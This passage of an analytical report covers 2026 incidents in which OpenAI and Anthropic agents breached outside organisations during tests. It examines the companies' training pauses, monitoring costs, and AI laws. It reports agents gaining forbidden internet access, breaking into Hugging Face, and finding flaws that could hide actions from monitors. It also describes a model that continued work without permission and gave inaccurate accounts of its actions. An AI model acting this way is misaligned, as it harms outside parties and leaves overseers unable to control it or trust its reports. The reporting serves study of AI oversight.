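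Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were.

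Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, two by an OpenAI model and most of the others by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

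### What the companies stopped

The two companies responded with several pauses, which differed a good deal in scope.

| Company and month | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | Some training of models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | "Great cost and delays", no total |
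| Anthropic, August | Followed the disclosure of its three breaches | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | No total; a competitive disadvantage, by its own account |
| OpenAI, September | Unauthorised actions by GPT-6.1 Astra in tests | Planned October release | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | No figure |
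| Anthropic, by November | Need for stronger security | One stage of pretraining; some tests with internet access | Not public | No figure |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI's two long accounts of its response in August don't mention its Safety and Security Committee, the non-profit body that can halt a release. OpenAI may have consulted the committee privately, but it presented the pause as the company's decision.

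#### August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the Hugging Face break-in, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the most dangerous level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

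Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. Alder, the invented developer that spends $30 billion a year on compute, spends $15 million in less than five hours.

The safeguards that OpenAI added cost much more than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If $4 billion of Alder's yearly compute needed monitoring, that would add $800 million a year. This is about seven times the cost of a two-week pause that left a tenth of Alder's chips idle, which would be about $115 million. Managers would also have to approve the monitoring expense every year, whereas a pause is soon over.

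OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public that August, disagreed less about the danger than they seemed to. Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a role reversal and noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules. But on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

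#### September

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and ask a public chatbot for help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

In August OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the most serious alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether this alert was one of these. If it was, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed, only a month after the company announced it. The monitor worked, so the delay had more to do with habits and authority than with technology.

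OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The public learned of the pause within hours of learning that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the two. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

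OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it let teams of agents try to escape from its training environments. OpenAI had left a few connections open after July for measurements, logs and logins, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

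In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations hadn't verified this. So OpenAI alone judged whether it had met its own condition for restarting.

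#### Training without the internet

OpenAI also announced in October that it would train its most advanced models without internet access. Anthropic had begun to restrict access for its newest models two weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026).

This had looked very expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He doubted that the benefit justified the burden for a company that did it alone. An OpenAI security engineer had also explained that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools.

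OpenAI found a cheaper method, which was to store a large collection of web pages and build simulated websites so that a model can practise searching without contacting anyone else's server. Adler's estimate was for a stricter separation of whole data centres, so he may still be right. But the apparent choice between safety and useful training depended partly on engineering, and OpenAI did that engineering only after its models had attacked other people's computers.

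#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company was responding to concerns from its own researchers. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

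The new model was also less likely to give up when a task became hard. Customers want an agent that finishes difficult work, but OpenAI had found in July that a persistent model may look for ways around a restriction that would have stopped earlier models. The same training can therefore make a product both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI gave up some of the commercial advantage in this case, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside the company forced it to.

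The loss was temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November for professional use and for use in other companies' products, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship model, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release the earlier one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

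Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and an open letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the same theme. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies would then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and governments would cooperate globally.

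Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and four groups began work at OpenAI in November. This is much how Anthropic's "race to the top" is supposed to work, with one company copying another's promise. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice, and it doesn't delay a model unless somebody acts on what they find.

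The second and third steps need other companies and governments to take part. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the whole industry had no need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Anthropic's written policy on pausing depends on its lead over competitors. The companies have been willing to stop alone for days or weeks, but their proposals for longer restraint mostly require others to join.

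In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described what such an agreement might look like. He wants developers to accept a common limit on capability until they can monitor models better. They would agree on how to measure progress and what a company must demonstrate before exceeding the limit, such as a new way to detect bad behaviour that doesn't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

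One of his suggested measures is **perplexity**, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they would be.

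A limit based only on a model's perplexity after pretraining would be easy to get around. Developers test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that figure. Pachocki therefore proposes combining several measures. No company had agreed to a limit when he published the essay.

Secrecy would be another problem. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted either option for its whole next generation of models.

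Keeping a model inside a company protects customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal too. It would also make a common pace harder to maintain, because of the hidden-model problem that Fudenberg and Koh identified. If Alder's best model stays secret for a year, its rivals can't tell whether Alder is keeping its promise. Evaluators inside each company could help if they were allowed to report a few facts, such as whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit, instead of having to keep everything confidential.

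### What the laws change

Law can make restraint more attractive to a company by punishing it for taking risks or by requiring its rivals to take the same precautions.

Suppose a two-month delay for testing costs Alder $200 million, of which $150 million is business from customers who switch to rivals. If a law required every developer to run the same tests, most of the $150 million loss would disappear. A law that required only a published safety policy would do little to offset the $200 million cost, unless Alder had promised in that policy to run the tests and faced a large penalty for breaking the promise.

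| Rule | Main requirement | Strongest penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Penalty powers since August; no fine known |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report certain incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January; no fine known |
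| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed on 29 September |

The EU AI Act comes closest to changing what a risky release costs. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. For Alder, with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days' sales. If managers thought there was a one-in-four chance of that fine, its expected cost would be $75 million. That might decide a close case, but it wouldn't outweigh the $200 million cost of the delay, although losing the European market could.

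The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The 2026 incidents happened at that stage, and an internal research model was the main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face. The Act's duties matter more once OpenAI wants to sell a model in Europe.

California's law, SB 53, mainly requires publication, though large developers must also follow the framework they publish. The maximum fine equals what Alder earns in about 53 minutes. A company that breaks its framework may lose more from bad publicity or a lawsuit than from the fine. A company can limit its legal exposure by promising less, as critics say OpenAI did in its compliance document.

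SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" but defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified.

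OpenAI has asked California to extend the law. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for mandatory monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would affect what companies spend as well as what they publish. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, and a law would make its competitors pay too. That would help OpenAI compete, especially against developers with less money, but the proposal would also have covered the tests in which OpenAI's own agents went wrong.

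New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given a company a legal reason to wait, even if customers and investors were pressing for a release. The final law follows California's approach instead.

American competition law may make it harder for AI companies to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back new models, a court could treat the agreement as rivals restricting supply. A law that set a limit, or allowed them to agree on one, would reduce that risk. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters, but President Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

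Three days after that remark, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require any company to delay anything. A board committee and an outside auditor could still help a company's own staff to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the accord added little to what they were doing in that area.

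### How the four views did

As the economic view predicts, the pauses were short, and OpenAI kept serving customers throughout. Its August pause stopped some kinds of training while other research continued. But OpenAI was raising money and preparing to sell shares, which should have made it especially reluctant to stop. It still paused twice and gave up a release. A defender of the economic view can answer that another break-in would have frightened investors more than a short delay. That may be true, but if the need for money explains both stopping and carrying on, it doesn't predict much.

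Competition did not drive out the companies that paused. OpenAI first paused in August and was releasing new flagship models again by November. But these pauses were too short to show whether competition would drive out a company that paused for longer. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer that made no progress during OpenAI's two pauses, 25 days in total, would end up about 15% behind on that measure, a gap it could recover from. No company tried a six-month pause, which would leave a developer behind by a factor of almost three. The conditions that companies attach to longer slowdowns suggest that they fear competition a great deal, whether or not they are right to.

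Events in October give some support to the view that technology requires certain kinds of organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic have different boards and had disagreed in public, yet within two weeks of each other both restricted internet access for their best models. They may have been reacting to the same technical danger, or OpenAI may have copied Anthropic. Either way, the danger changed how both companies ran their training but not their boards or owners, which roughly fits Hickson and his co-authors' finding that technology mainly affects work close to production.

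People's choices best explain why the same kind of warning had different results. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May, but testing continued. In September, a smaller breach stopped nearly all work on the company's most capable models, although its chips, investors and rivals were much the same. The break-in at Hugging Face had changed what managers regarded as dangerous. Lawmakers had much less influence because the laws in force let companies decide whether to pause.
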